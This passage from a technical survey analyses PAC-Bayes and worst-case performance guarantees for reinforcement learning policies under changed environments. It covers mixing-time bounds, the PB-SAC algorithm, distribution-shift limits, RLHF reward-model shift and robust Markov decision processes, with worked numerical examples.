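Both returns are averages over policies drawn from P. The other terms are:

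- T is the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves the penalty.
- S is (1 − γ²ᴴ)/(1 − γ²), where H is the number of steps in a run. It is the sum of the squared discount factors, and is about 50 for long runs at γ = 0.99.
- τ_min is the smallest value, over all ε, of τ(ε) × [(2 − ε)/(1 − ε)]². The multiplier is at least 4. For the two rooms, τ_min is 307.
- KL(P ‖ P₀) and δ have the same roles as in the theorem for new environments.

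Importance weights are necessary because one policy collects the data but the theorem covers many others. When estimating another policy's average, a run counts double if that policy is twice as likely as the data-collecting policy to produce it.

This derivation of the penalty leaves out the weights. Changing step h of one run changes the average return by at most γʰ⁻¹R_max/T. Squaring these limits and adding them over all steps and runs gives R_max²S/T. Daniel Paulin's inequality for Markov chains then limits how far the average return can be from its expected value, and τ_min accounts for the dependence between steps. The change of measure used in the earlier proof extends the result to every posterior.

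The new bound needs only about ten times as much data when γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99. But it improves on the earlier bound partly because it covers only a single average return, while the earlier one covered a whole value function.

With the same 1,000 runs, KL divergence of 10 and 95% confidence, a τ_min of 100 gives a penalty of 8.2 R_max. A policy with an average return of 60 R_max would get a certificate of about 52 R_max. The next table compares this with other methods.

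| Method | τ_min | Penalty, in multiples of R_max (maximum return: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing-time bound | 100 | 8.2 |
| Mixing-time bound, two-room robot | 307 | 14 |
| PAC-Bayes bound on whole runs | not needed | 9.3 |
| Held-out bound for one fixed policy | not needed | 3.9 |

The bound is not vacuous, but in this example it beats the whole-run bound only if τ_min is below about 128, and users seldom know τ_min. When independent runs are available, the older theorem gives a similar guarantee with one fewer assumption. The mixing-time bound has a real advantage only for systems that mix quickly relative to the length of their runs.

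### PB-SAC

Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into a training algorithm called PB-SAC. It extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method that trains a policy network, the actor, alongside critic networks that estimate the return each action will bring. The policy posterior in PB-SAC is a Gaussian centred on the actor's weights. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm does the following:

1. It collects 100 fresh runs of 500 steps with the current actor and uses them to estimate the mixing time.
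2. It splits the runs into two parts and adjusts the posterior on one part to raise the certified return.
3. It computes the certificate from the other part.
4. It freezes the actor while the critics adapt to 256 policies drawn from the posterior.

Without the last step, performance dropped sharply after each update and then slowly recovered. The algorithm also uses the posterior to explore, often drawing several policies from it and following the one whose action has the critics' highest value estimate.

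The tests used four tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), in which simulated bodies learn to move forward. Over a million steps of training, PB-SAC performed about as well as SAC, and the certified return rose as the policies improved. On HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps. In a version of Ant with long-delayed rewards, PB-SAC eventually outperformed both SAC and PBAC, an earlier exploration method based on PAC-Bayes.

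Zitouni and colleagues plotted the certificates without tabulating their values, but we can estimate the penalty from the settings. At the 90% confidence used for PB-SAC, with τ_min at 100 and a KL divergence of 10, the penalty would be 25 R_max even if all 100 runs went into the certificate. The maximum return is about 99 R_max, so the bound would still be informative for a good policy, but much weaker than in the example with 1,000 runs.

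### Gaps between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem requires a value at least as large as the true τ_min, which PB-SAC estimates from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades. If the two rooms in the patrol example give the same rewards, the rewards don't indicate which room the robot is in, and the estimate could be far too low, perhaps a single step. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that underestimates make the certificate overconfident. As precautions, they also check correlations between state features and keep the largest estimate so far. But mixing time is a worst case over all states, including ones the robot never visited, so these precautions cannot rule out an underestimate.

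The paper also doesn't say whether its estimate includes the multiplier in τ_min. For the two rooms, using the mixing time of 69 without the multiplier would give a penalty of 6.8 R_max in the 1,000-run example, instead of the 14 R_max the theorem requires.

In a separate test on HalfCheetah, they fixed the mixing time at values from 1 to 1,000 and report that the certificates stayed meaningful throughout. This test shows how sensitive the certificates are to the mixing time, but doesn't establish its correct value. By definition, τ_min is at least 4, so the theorem doesn't support the certificates computed with a value of 1. With a value of 1,000 and 100 runs, the penalty would be 36 R_max even if the KL divergence were zero.

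The importance weights are a more serious problem. Very large weights make the average unstable, so Zitouni and colleagues analyse the effect of clipping them at a maximum value. When rewards are non-negative, clipping can only lower the estimated return, so the estimate stays conservative. However, their implementation also rescales the weights to add up to one, and this argument doesn't cover rescaling, which can raise the estimate. For example, if every run in the sample had a true weight of 0.1, rescaling would multiply the estimated return by ten, even though clipping would leave the weights unchanged.

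There also seems to be a gap in the proof for weighted returns. Changing one action can reduce a run's weight to zero and remove its entire return from the average, a much larger change than the γʰ⁻¹R_max/T that the proof allows for one step. Zitouni and colleagues assume that weighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max, but this doesn't rule out such a large change. The theorem is better supported when the data come from the policy being evaluated, so no weights are needed.

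PB-SAC also moves its policy prior during training. At first, each reset moves the prior's centre 99% of the way to the posterior's centre. This doesn't invalidate an individual certificate, because the algorithm collects fresh runs after setting the prior. But a million steps produce 50 certificates, each with a 10% chance of failure, so as many as five could be false on average. Making all 50 hold at once with 90% confidence would raise the penalty by only about 14% at a KL divergence of 10.

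PB-SAC chooses the posterior without using the runs that go into the certificate, so a held-out bound with no KL term would suffice. At a KL divergence of 10, removing the term would reduce the penalty from 25 R_max to about 12 R_max.

### Certificates for a trained policy's predicted return

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025), Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues trained policies on five MuJoCo tasks with REDQ, an actor-critic method that uses ten critics, then froze each policy and ran it 100 times. They used these runs to train a second network to predict the discounted return from each state. Their certificate is a PAC-Bayes bound on the squared error of these predictions, and they tested it on another 100 runs.

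The simplest certificate used a prior that did not depend on the data. Another used a prior trained on half of the runs. A recursive version split the runs into up to six portions and used the predictor from each portion as the prior for the next.

For fully trained policies, the bounds were fairly tight. The single-split bound was 1.04 to 2.85 times the test error. Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that deeper recursion generally gives the tightest bounds, but in their own tables for fully trained policies, the single split gave a lower bound than six portions in 20 of 25 cases. Early in training, the bounds could be very loose. For one Hopper policy, the six-portion bound was 2.85 and the test error was 0.155.

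These certificates depend on a doubtful assumption that the data points are independent. Tasdighi and colleagues kept every third or fifth state, depending on the task, to reduce the dependence between steps, and then applied a theorem for independent data. But at their discount factor of 0.99, the return from one state includes 95% of the return from the state five steps later. The data points are therefore far from independent, and the bounds are probably too low. The good match with test error doesn't show that the bounds are valid, because a bound can exceed the error in every test and still not hold with the stated confidence.

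A policy's return can be predicted accurately and still be low. A user who wants a guarantee on the return itself can get one from the same 100 runs, without a second network. Because the runs are independent and the policy is fixed, a held-out bound shows with 97.5% confidence that the expected return falls below the average over those runs by at most 13.6% of the maximum return.

### Changed dynamics

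None of these certificates covers a change in the dynamics. An experiment by Fard and colleagues comes closest in this work. It used Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. They estimated the value function of a policy in the original problem and used it as the centre of the prior in two altered versions. In one version the car's acceleration had twice the effect, and in the other the reward fell with altitude. They then collected 100 short runs in each version and used their bound to decide how much weight to give the prior.

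With the stronger acceleration, using the bound to choose the prior's weight led to full weight and an average error of 1.03, compared with 2.35 from the new data alone. With the altered reward, the same method gave the misleading prior a weight of only 0.06, and the error was 0.07, compared with 2.38 at full weight.

The method worked despite a wrong prior because it had data from the altered problem. A policy used zero-shot has no such data, and all of these theorems set the shift limit B to zero, so their guarantees don't cover a changed environment. For example, a robot could have a near-perfect certificate from 1,000 runs on a dry floor and still crash on every run on a wet one.

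## Bounds when test environments come from a different distribution

A user can extend a PAC-Bayes certificate from a distribution D to a changed distribution D′ by assuming a limit on the size of the change. Majumdar and colleagues derived such a bound assuming only that the KL divergence of D′ from D is at most B, so the user doesn't have to predict which obstacles will get bigger or which rooms will become more common.

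### Deriving the robust bound

The derivation starts from the change-of-measure inequality in the proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem. It holds for any two distributions, and its usual name in this setting is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality. Putting D′ in place of the posterior, D in place of the prior and the cost in place of Δ gives

C(D′) ≤ KL(D′ ‖ D) + ln(average of e^cost under D).

By assumption, the KL term is at most B. The last term is harder to deal with because D is unknown, so nobody can observe an average under D. But the training rooms are a sample from D, and the PAC-Bayes theorem applies to any cost between 0 and 1. Since e^cost lies between 1 and e, the rescaled quantity (e^cost − 1)/(e − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Applying the square-root form of the theorem to this quantity gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

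average of e^cost under D ≤ training average of e^cost + (e − 1)√(R/2),

where R is the same as before. Combining the two inequalities gives the robust bound:

C(D′) ≤ B + ln[training average of e^cost + (e − 1)√(R/2)].

Every term on the right side of the bound except B comes from the training data and the user's choices. As in the original theorem, the costs are averages over policies drawn from the posterior.

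If every run costs 0 or 1, the training average of e^cost is 1 + (e − 1)Ĉ, and the bound becomes

C(D′) ≤ B + ln[1 + (e − 1)(Ĉ + √(R/2))].

The inner bracket is the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, so the posterior that minimises the ordinary bound also minimises the robust one, whatever the value of B. For collision costs, training on the robust objective produces the same policies as training on the ordinary bound, but the guarantee covers more distributions. With fractional costs, the exponential gives somewhat more weight to high-cost runs, but B still does not affect which policies training selects.

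Majumdar and colleagues also give a more general inequality for f-divergences, which include KL divergence and total variation. An f-divergence is the average under D of f(D′/D), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For KL divergence, the general inequality is slightly weaker than the Donsker-Varadhan inequality because it replaces the logarithm of the average of e^cost with that average minus 1.

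### A tighter version with two constraints

The additive bound becomes very loose as B grows. For their final certificates, Majumdar and colleagues use two KL constraints instead:

kl(Ĉ ‖ c) ≤ R and kl(c′ ‖ c) ≤ B.

Here c is the unknown cost under D, and c′ is the unknown cost under D′. The robust certificate is the largest c′ for which some c satisfies both constraints. In practice, the user computes the ordinary certificate from the first constraint and substitutes it for c in the second.

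The second constraint holds because discarding information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Suppose someone draws a room, runs the robot and records only whether it crashed. The KL divergence between the crash records under D′ and D is then at most the KL divergence between the two distributions of rooms. A crash has probability C(D′) under D′ and C(D) under D, so the divergence between the records is kl(C(D′) ‖ C(D)). For a fractional cost, the same argument works if the record is instead the result of a coin toss that comes up heads with probability equal to the cost of the run.

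The following table assumes an ordinary certificate of 0.07, which Majumdar and colleagues obtained from 5,000 simulated rooms. B is measured in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

| Shift limit B (nats) | Additive bound on test cost | Chained bound on test cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.114 | 0.07 |
| 0.0819 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.11 (vacuous) | 0.62 |
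| 2.66 | 2.77 (vacuous) | 1.00 (vacuous) |

The two forms nearly agree at 0.0819, the limit in Majumdar and colleagues' simulated test, but the additive form is vacuous from B = 0.89. The reason is that the Donsker-Varadhan inequality also holds for any positive multiple λ of the cost. Dividing by λ gives

C(D′) ≤ [B + ln(average of e^(λ × cost) under D)] / λ.

The additive form fixes λ at 1. For costs of 0 or 1, the chained form gives the same result as choosing the best λ. The best λ is 1.16 at B = 0.0819, where fixing λ at 1 does little harm, but the best λ rises to 3.06 at B = 1.

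The worst D′ within the limit makes crash rooms more common and all other rooms rarer. At B = 0.0819, each crash room becomes 2.8 times as likely and each other room 0.87 times as likely. At B = 1, the factors are 8.8 and 0.41. If the true cost under D is 0.07, these distributions reach the chained bound exactly, so a KL limit alone cannot support a tighter one.

The bound becomes vacuous when B is large enough for D′ to contain only crash rooms. Restricting D to a set of rooms with probability p is a shift of ln(1/p) nats, so with an ordinary certificate of 0.07, the bound becomes vacuous at ln(1/0.07) = 2.66 nats. A better policy lowers the bound, but slowly. Reducing the ordinary certificate from 0.07 to 0.01 lowers the bound at one nat from 0.62 to 0.36.

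KL divergence also adds up over independent features of the environment, so small changes in many features can together exceed a small limit. In the simulated test by Majumdar and colleagues, all the obstacles in a room had the same radius. If each of 30 obstacles had its own independent radius, the same change in the distribution of radii would give a KL divergence of 30 × 0.0819, or 2.46 nats. With an ordinary certificate of 0.07, the bound would then be 0.97 instead of 0.19, even though the distribution of each obstacle's radius would have changed no more than before.

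### Reading the bound backwards

Only the ordinary certificate depends on the random training sample. If C(D) is at most 0.07, the second constraint holds for every D′, at any distance from D. The bound therefore holds for all values of B at once, with the same 99% confidence, and the user doesn't have to choose B before computing it.

The user can start from an acceptable cost and find the largest tolerable shift. Since kl(0.2 ‖ 0.07) is 0.0895, the robot's expected cost stays below 0.2 for shifts up to about 0.09 nats. The limit is 0.006 nats for a cost below 0.1 and 0.67 nats for a cost below 0.5.

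Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a system's stability as the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution at which its average loss reaches a chosen threshold. They argue that engineers can more easily decide how much loss they would tolerate than how many nats of shift to expect. They compare this approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, which people found credible because only an unrealistic amount of hidden confounding could explain it away.

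One of their examples shows why average performance isn't enough. Two classifiers predicted healthcare use almost equally well on new data from 2015, the year of their training data, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. For a robot whose runs cost 0 or 1, however, stability depends only on the crash rate, so it ranks policies in the same order as average cost. It adds information only when costs can fall between 0 and 1. If a policy costs 0.07 in every room, reweighting the rooms can't raise its average cost, so its stability at a threshold of 0.2 is infinite. A policy that crashes in 7% of rooms has the same average cost but a stability of only 0.09 nats.

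*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls such measures more intuitive than ones that require the user to fix the size of the shift in advance. That is fair, at least as far as the calculation goes, because the user doesn't have to choose a value of B, and two customers with different tolerances can use the same certificate.

But someone still has to judge whether D′ is within 0.09 nats of D, and the training rooms provide no evidence about that. A

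 distance of 0.09 nats is also hard to picture. In the earlier example with 10 cm and 20 cm obstacles, reducing the share of 10 cm rooms from 50% to 29% reaches this limit. If even a few test rooms have obstacles of a size that never occurred in training, the KL divergence is infinite and the backwards reading gives no guarantee.

Namkoong and colleagues think this last restriction matters little in practice, because they apply the KL divergence to the distribution of costs, which they usually model as continuous over a long range. An unfamiliar obstacle doesn't have to produce an unfamiliar cost, and the robot's cost is still either 0 or 1. The divergence is then no longer infinite, but the user has to assume in advance how much the distribution of crashes will change, which is very close to assuming the conclusion.

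*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) uses a measure of distribution shift that allows both reweighting existing data points and moving them to new values. New environments therefore don't make the distance infinite, but the user has to choose two parameters that set how much each kind of change counts. One example finds the smallest combined change that raises a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%.

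### Other distances as shift limits

KL divergence is only one possible measure, and other distances lead to simpler rules.

Total variation directly limits the rise in expected cost, so

C(D′) ≤ C(D) + TV(D′, D).

This needs no assumption beyond the limit itself. It allows completely new environments as long as they are rare. However, it treats all the probability that moves as if it went from rooms where the policy is perfectly safe to rooms where it is certain to crash.

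A bounded density ratio gives a multiplicative rule. If no environment is more than ρ times as likely under D′ as under D, then

C(D′) ≤ ρ × C(D).

The added assumption is that D′ contains no new environments and makes no old one much more common. D′ can then be any subpopulation that makes up at least 1/ρ of D. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses this idea to find the subpopulation of a given size on which a model does worst. Its method can also hold part of the distribution fixed. For the robot, a user could let obstacle sizes change within each building type but keep the mix of building types the same, which rules out some of the worst cases.

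The Wasserstein rule requires a smoothness constant L. If moving an environment by a distance d changes its expected cost by at most L × d, then

C(D′) ≤ C(D) + L × W(D′, D).

The next table applies all four rules to the three test distributions from the earlier obstacle example. The certificate under D is 0.07, and the Wasserstein column assumes that expected cost changes by at most 0.02 per centimetre of radius.

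| Test distribution D′ | KL divergence | Density ratio | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% at 10 cm, 75% at 20 cm | 0.23 | 0.105 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 50% at 10 cm, 40% at 20 cm, 10% at 30 cm | no bound | no bound | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 50% at 10 cm, 40% at 20 cm, 10% at 100 cm | no bound | no bound | 0.17 | 0.23 |

In the top row, the worst case is that every crash happens in a room with 20 cm obstacles. Those rooms are 1.5 times as common under D′, so the cost rises from 0.07 to 0.105, and the density ratio gives exactly this answer. The other rules also allow for reweightings other than D′.

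The multiplicative rule is most useful for very safe policies. With a certificate of 0.001, a density ratio of 1.5 bounds the test cost at 0.0015, while a total variation of 0.25 bounds it at 0.251. The total variation rule can't guarantee a failure rate of one in a thousand runs unless the total variation is below 0.001. Both bounds get looser as the number of features grows, as do bounds based on KL divergence. If 30 independent features each have a density ratio of 1.5, the ratio for the whole room can reach about 190,000.

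The Wasserstein rule handles small changes to many rooms much better, but a collision cost isn't smooth in a single room. Averaging over layouts can remove this problem, since the crash rate over all layouts may rise gradually with obstacle radius. A user could then apply the rule to the distribution of radii, if everything else about the rooms stays the same. Running the policy at several radii would give an estimate of L, but only over the tested range, so applying an estimate from radii up to 20 cm to a one-metre pillar would be extrapolation.

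The distance must also reflect what is difficult for the policy. Radius may work for cylinders, but household objects have no such obvious scale. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021) uses a generative model that represents each object as a point in a learned abstract space and creates new objects from other points. It defines a Wasserstein ball in this space, generates difficult objects within it and retrains the policy on them. Its bound covers the worst-case *predicted* cost, so it guarantees the robot's real performance only as far as the learned predictions are correct.

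### Smooth changes to starting states and dynamics

Wang and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind, a smoothness constant times a distance, for changes to the starting state or the dynamics. It covers what they call reparameterisable reinforcement learning, where a computer can draw all the random numbers for a run in advance, and those numbers and the policy then determine the run. Many simulators with a fixed random seed work this way.

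This makes it possible to compare a training run and a test run that use the same random numbers, so they differ only because the environment changed. The theorem assumes that the test starting state is always within a distance ε of the training one, and that for any state, action and random numbers, the next states under the training and test dynamics are within ζ of each other.

The dynamics, policy and reward must also be smooth. Let L_s and L_a limit how fast the next state changes with the current state and the action, L_π how fast the action changes with the state, and L_r how fast the reward changes with the state. A small difference between two states can then grow in one step by a factor of at most

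ν = L_s + L_a × L_π.

The first term is the direct effect of the difference, and the product is its effect through the policy's changed action. With sums over t from 0 to T, the expected return changes by at most

- L_r × ε × Σ γᵗνᵗ for a change in starting states;
- L_r × ζ × Σ γᵗ(νᵗ − 1)/(ν − 1) for a change in dynamics.

An error in the dynamics is introduced again at every step, while an error in the starting state is introduced only once. The following values are for a run of 100 steps with no discounting, L_r = 1 and a shift of 0.001. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 101.

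| Growth per step, ν | Loss from changed starting states | Loss from changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 2.7 | 53 |

The loss from changed dynamics grows with the square of the run's length when ν = 1, as in the bound by Qian and colleagues, and exponentially when ν is above 1. Even if differences between states grow by only 5% per step, an error of one part in a thousand per step can reduce the return by half the maximum.

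Wang and colleagues tested the general pattern in a simulated system with random linear dynamics and runs of 128 steps. They trained neural-network policies, then shifted either the starting states or the dynamics by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units. The gap between training and test reward stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when the starting states changed, but grew from 11 to 73,300 when the dynamics changed. This supports the claim that errors in the dynamics accumulate. The experiment doesn't show how tight the bound is, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the gaps with its numerical values.

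They also note that the theorem doesn't apply to MDPs with discrete states, because their transitions are discontinuous. The same problem arises for a robot that touches things, since a tiny change in position can determine whether a wheel catches on a doorframe.

### An audit of shift bounds for neural networks

Bounds for changed distributions have a much longer history in supervised learning, where the problem is called domain adaptation. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2022) examines whether these bounds are useful in practice. It considers the case where the user has labelled data from the original distribution but only unlabelled data from the new one. For example, a hospital might have X-rays of its own patients but diagnoses only for X-rays from another hospital.

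In a survey of 25 published bounds, none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. Twenty-two of the bounds contained a term that nobody can estimate without labels from the new distribution. A common one is the combined error of the best single classifier on both distributions, which users typically assume is small.

Breitholtz and Johansson then evaluated four bounds, two from the literature and two that they adapted to PAC-Bayes. One task mixed ordinary handwritten digits with digits on photographic backgrounds, and changed the proportions between training and test. The other mixed two collections of chest X-rays. Both tasks were designed to be favourable, in that every kind of test image also occurred in training, the relation between images and labels stayed the same, and the maximum density ratio was known to be about 11.

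All four bounds were vacuous with ordinary priors over classifiers. Some became informative after Breitholtz and Johansson trained the prior on part of the data. The tightest overall was an additive bound, but one of its terms requires test labels, which they supplied for the analysis. The tightest bound that didn't need test labels used importance weighting, which weights each training image by how common it is in the test distribution relative to the training distribution.

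With importance weighting, the maximum density ratio multiplies the PAC-Bayes penalty but not the whole error. At a ratio of 11, multiplying the whole error would turn 0.07 into 0.77. Multiplying the penalty still makes 11,000 training images count there for only about as much as 1,000 would without a shift. Breitholtz and Johansson identify this interaction between the shift and the sampling error as an important source of looseness. The chained KL bound for policies has a milder form of the problem. At B = 0.0819, raising the ordinary certificate from 0.07 to 0.13 raises the bound on test cost from 0.19 to 0.28.

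The success with trained priors is also less impressive than it sounds. Breitholtz and Johansson treated the importance weights as exactly known, but in practice a user would have to estimate them, and small errors could change the bound considerably. Picard-Weibel and colleagues' objection to trained priors also applies, since a weighted held-out test might do as well.

A robot's user seldom needs this type of bound. A user who has a sample of test rooms and can simulate them can run the policy there and compute a held-out bound for D′. The KL bound is for the harder case where no test rooms are available and B must be assumed.

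### Policies trained from human feedback

Tang, Chen and He (2026) apply PAC-Bayes to language models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score new responses. Training then adjusts the language model's policy to earn high scores.

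The distribution changes during this process because of the policy itself. People judged responses from earlier policies, and as the policy changes, it produces responses that were rare in their data. The reward model may score these badly. Tang and colleagues limit the resulting error in the expected reward by

√(1 + χ²) × √(mean squared error of the reward model on its training distribution).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another f-divergence, between the distribution of prompts and responses under the new policy and the distribution used to train the reward model. The first factor, which they call the coverage coefficient, equals the root-mean-square density ratio. The bound follows because the average error under the new distribution equals the average, under the old one, of the density ratio times the error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most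 the product of the two root-mean-square values.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.1, a coverage coefficient of 3 adds 0.3 to the bound, and a coefficient of 10 adds 1, which makes the bound vacuous. Large coefficients are likely for long responses because the density ratios of the tokens (words or parts of words) multiply. If the average squared ratio is only 1.02 for each token, independently of the others, the coefficient for a 500-token response is about 141.

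The complete PAC-Bayes bound adds together this reward-shift term, a sampling error, and an error from clipping the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The KL divergence between the policy posterior and prior appears only in the sampling error. More prompts and responses shrink the sampling error but leave the reward-shift term unchanged.

This bound is hard to turn into a certificate. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's true error can't be observed directly, because people report only which response they prefer. They must also assume that the coverage coefficient is finite. A developer can calculate a response's probability under the old and new policies, but a few rare responses can dominate the average squared ratio of these probabilities, so an estimate from a sample can be far too low. Tang and colleagues mainly use the bound to give practical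 advice, such as collecting preference data closer to what the current policy produces.

They also show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of one factor for changed prompts and another for the changed policy. Developers have some control over the second factor, because they can stop training before the policy moves too far from the one people judged. They can't control what users will ask, so the factor for prompts depends on an assumption about deployment.

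## Worst-case guarantees for altered dynamics and altered observations

A robust Markov decision process limits how much the dynamics can change at each step of a run, instead of how much the distribution of whole environments can change. The guarantee covers the worst dynamics within that limit, so the user doesn't have to specify how likely each possibility is.

### The robust Bellman equation

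An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) has one distribution over next states for each state s and action a. A robust MDP keeps that distribution as the nominal model and adds an uncertainty set U(s, a), which usually contains every distribution within some radius of the nominal one. The radius limits how far the dynamics can shift, as measured by total variation, KL divergence or another distance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973.

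It helps to imagine an adversary who knows the policy and picks the dynamics in the set that hurt it most. The robust value V(s) is the best return that a policy can guarantee from state s against this adversary. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of E_P[V(s′)] }.

Here r(s, a) is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and E_P[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state under the distribution P. The ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy is the same without the minimum.

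*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) solves the equation by value iteration. This starts with V equal to zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. The minimum is easy to find even though it is over infinitely many distributions. For total variation, the adversary moves as much probability as the radius allows from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one.

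In a two-state example, a robot is either driving or crashed, and a crash is permanent and earns no reward. While driving, the robot can go fast for a reward of 1 per step or slowly for 0.8. It never crashes in the nominal model, so with γ = 0.9, driving fast has a value of 10 and driving slowly has a value of 8.

The user trusts the model less at high speed and sets a total variation radius of 0.1 for driving fast and 0.02 for driving slowly. The worst dynamics turn all of this into crash probability, so the value V of the driving state satisfies

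V = max(1 + 0.9 × 0.90 × V, 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.98 × V).

Always driving fast gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, and always driving slowly gives V = 0.8/(1 − 0.882) = 6.78. The solution is 6.78, since driving fast for one step and slowly afterwards would give only 1 + 0.81 × 6.78 = 6.49. Under the robust policy, the robot therefore drives slowly and has a guaranteed return of 6.78. If the nominal model is right, its return is 8 instead of the 10 it could have achieved.

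The answer depends heavily on the radii. With a radius of 0.1 for both speeds, driving slowly would be worth only 4.21, and the robust policy would drive fast. Slowing down would lower the reward and no longer reduce the crash probability that the adversary can add.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose the dynamics separately for each state and action. Researchers call such an uncertainty set (s, a)-rectangular, because in a rectangle the choice of one coordinate doesn't restrict the other. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but allows the choice for one action to restrict the choices for other actions in the same state.

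Rectangularity makes the problem solvable because it lets the adversary choose the dynamics in each state independently, just as a policy chooses its actions. Finding the worst dynamics for a fixed policy is then an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. The adversary's actions in this MDP are the allowed distributions, and the rewards have the opposite sign.

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Grand-Clément adapts a proof whose setting can be pictured as a patrol that earns a reward only in its starting room. The adversary tries to delay the patrol from getting back there, but the probabilities of entering each room must add up to 1, which links the rooms. The most damaging plan is a tour that visits every room exactly once before going back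 to the start. Computing the worst-case return would therefore determine whether the building has such a tour, which is a standard hard problem.

Grand-Clément also proves a converse. The robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution only if the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, at least after all mixtures of its members are added. Some other sets remain tractable for a restricted class of rewards, such as rewards that don't depend on the next state.

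Rectangularity makes the certificate pessimistic. Suppose a robot's steering pulls slightly to one side, the same way everywhere, but the user doesn't know which side. A rectangular set also includes dynamics in which the steering pulls left whenever there is an obstacle on the left and right whenever there is one on the right, so the certificate covers a fault that no real robot has.

Links between actions can matter just as much. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and two actions, which we can picture as a robot choosing between two doors. On each attempt, the left door opens with an unknown probability p and the right door with probability 1 − p. The room beyond pays 1 per step forever, entering by the right door pays an extra 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. If the robot tries the left door with probability x, its expected return is

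2 × [xp + 2(1 − x)(1 − p)] / [1 + xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

For a given x, the worst p is either 0 or 1, so the guaranteed return is the smaller of 4(1 − x)/(2 − x) and 2x/(1 + x). The first decreases as x increases and the second increases, so the guaranteed return is highest where they are equal. This gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, or x = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.73, and a guaranteed return of about 0.845.

This set is s-rectangular, because a single p determines both doors' probabilities. If the user makes it (s, a)-rectangular, the adversary can choose each door's probability separately and keep both shut. The guaranteed return then drops from 0.845 to zero, although the real doors have not changed.

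Adapting during a run also tends not to improve the guarantee when the set is rectangular. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a reward and the other never does, but which is which is unknown. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory picks at random and guarantees 2.37. A policy that tries one action, remembers the result and acts on it guarantees 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. But if the set also contains every success probability between 0 and 1, the guarantee falls to 2.37, because the adversary can make both actions succeed half the time, so remembering past results doesn't help the policy choose.

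More generally, for convex s-rectangular sets, some policy without memory always achieves the best possible guarantee. This makes the policy easier to compute. But it also means that abilities a zero-shot policy may need, such as noticing early in a run that the floor is slippery, do not improve the best possible guarantee.

### How small changes accumulate

A change that is barely noticeable in one step can cause a large loss over a long run. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the altered dynamics differ from the nominal ones by a total variation of at most ε in every state and action. Write V for a policy's value under the nominal dynamics P and V′ for its value under the altered dynamics P′. Since the reward for the current step is the same in both cases, the difference is

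V − V′ = γ(P − P′)V + γP′(V − V′),

where PV means the expected value of the next state.

The first term is the damage from one altered step. Values differ from one another by at most 1/(1 − γ), and the altered step moves at most ε of the probability, so this term is at most γε/(1 − γ). The second term carries forward the loss from later steps, discounted by γ. If the largest loss from any state is L, then L ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γL, which gives

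L ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 99 and the maximum return is 100, so a change of one percentage point per step seems to allow the loss of nearly all the return.

The bound is too high because it counts some losses more than once. A run can only go wrong for the first time once. A coupling argument takes this into account by running the policy in both versions of the environment side by side, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. As long as the two runs are in the same state, they can move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. While they are together they earn the same rewards, and after they separate the difference is at most 1 per step. The loss is therefore at most the sum over t of γᵗ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], which equals

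γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)].

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is about 50. The next table gives other values at γ = 0.99, along with the guaranteed return of a policy that earns the full 100 under the nominal dynamics.

| Change per step, ε | Simple bound on loss | Coupling bound on loss | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 91 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 495 (vacuous) | 83.2 | 16.8 |
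| 0.1 | 990 (vacuous) | 90.8 | 9.2 |

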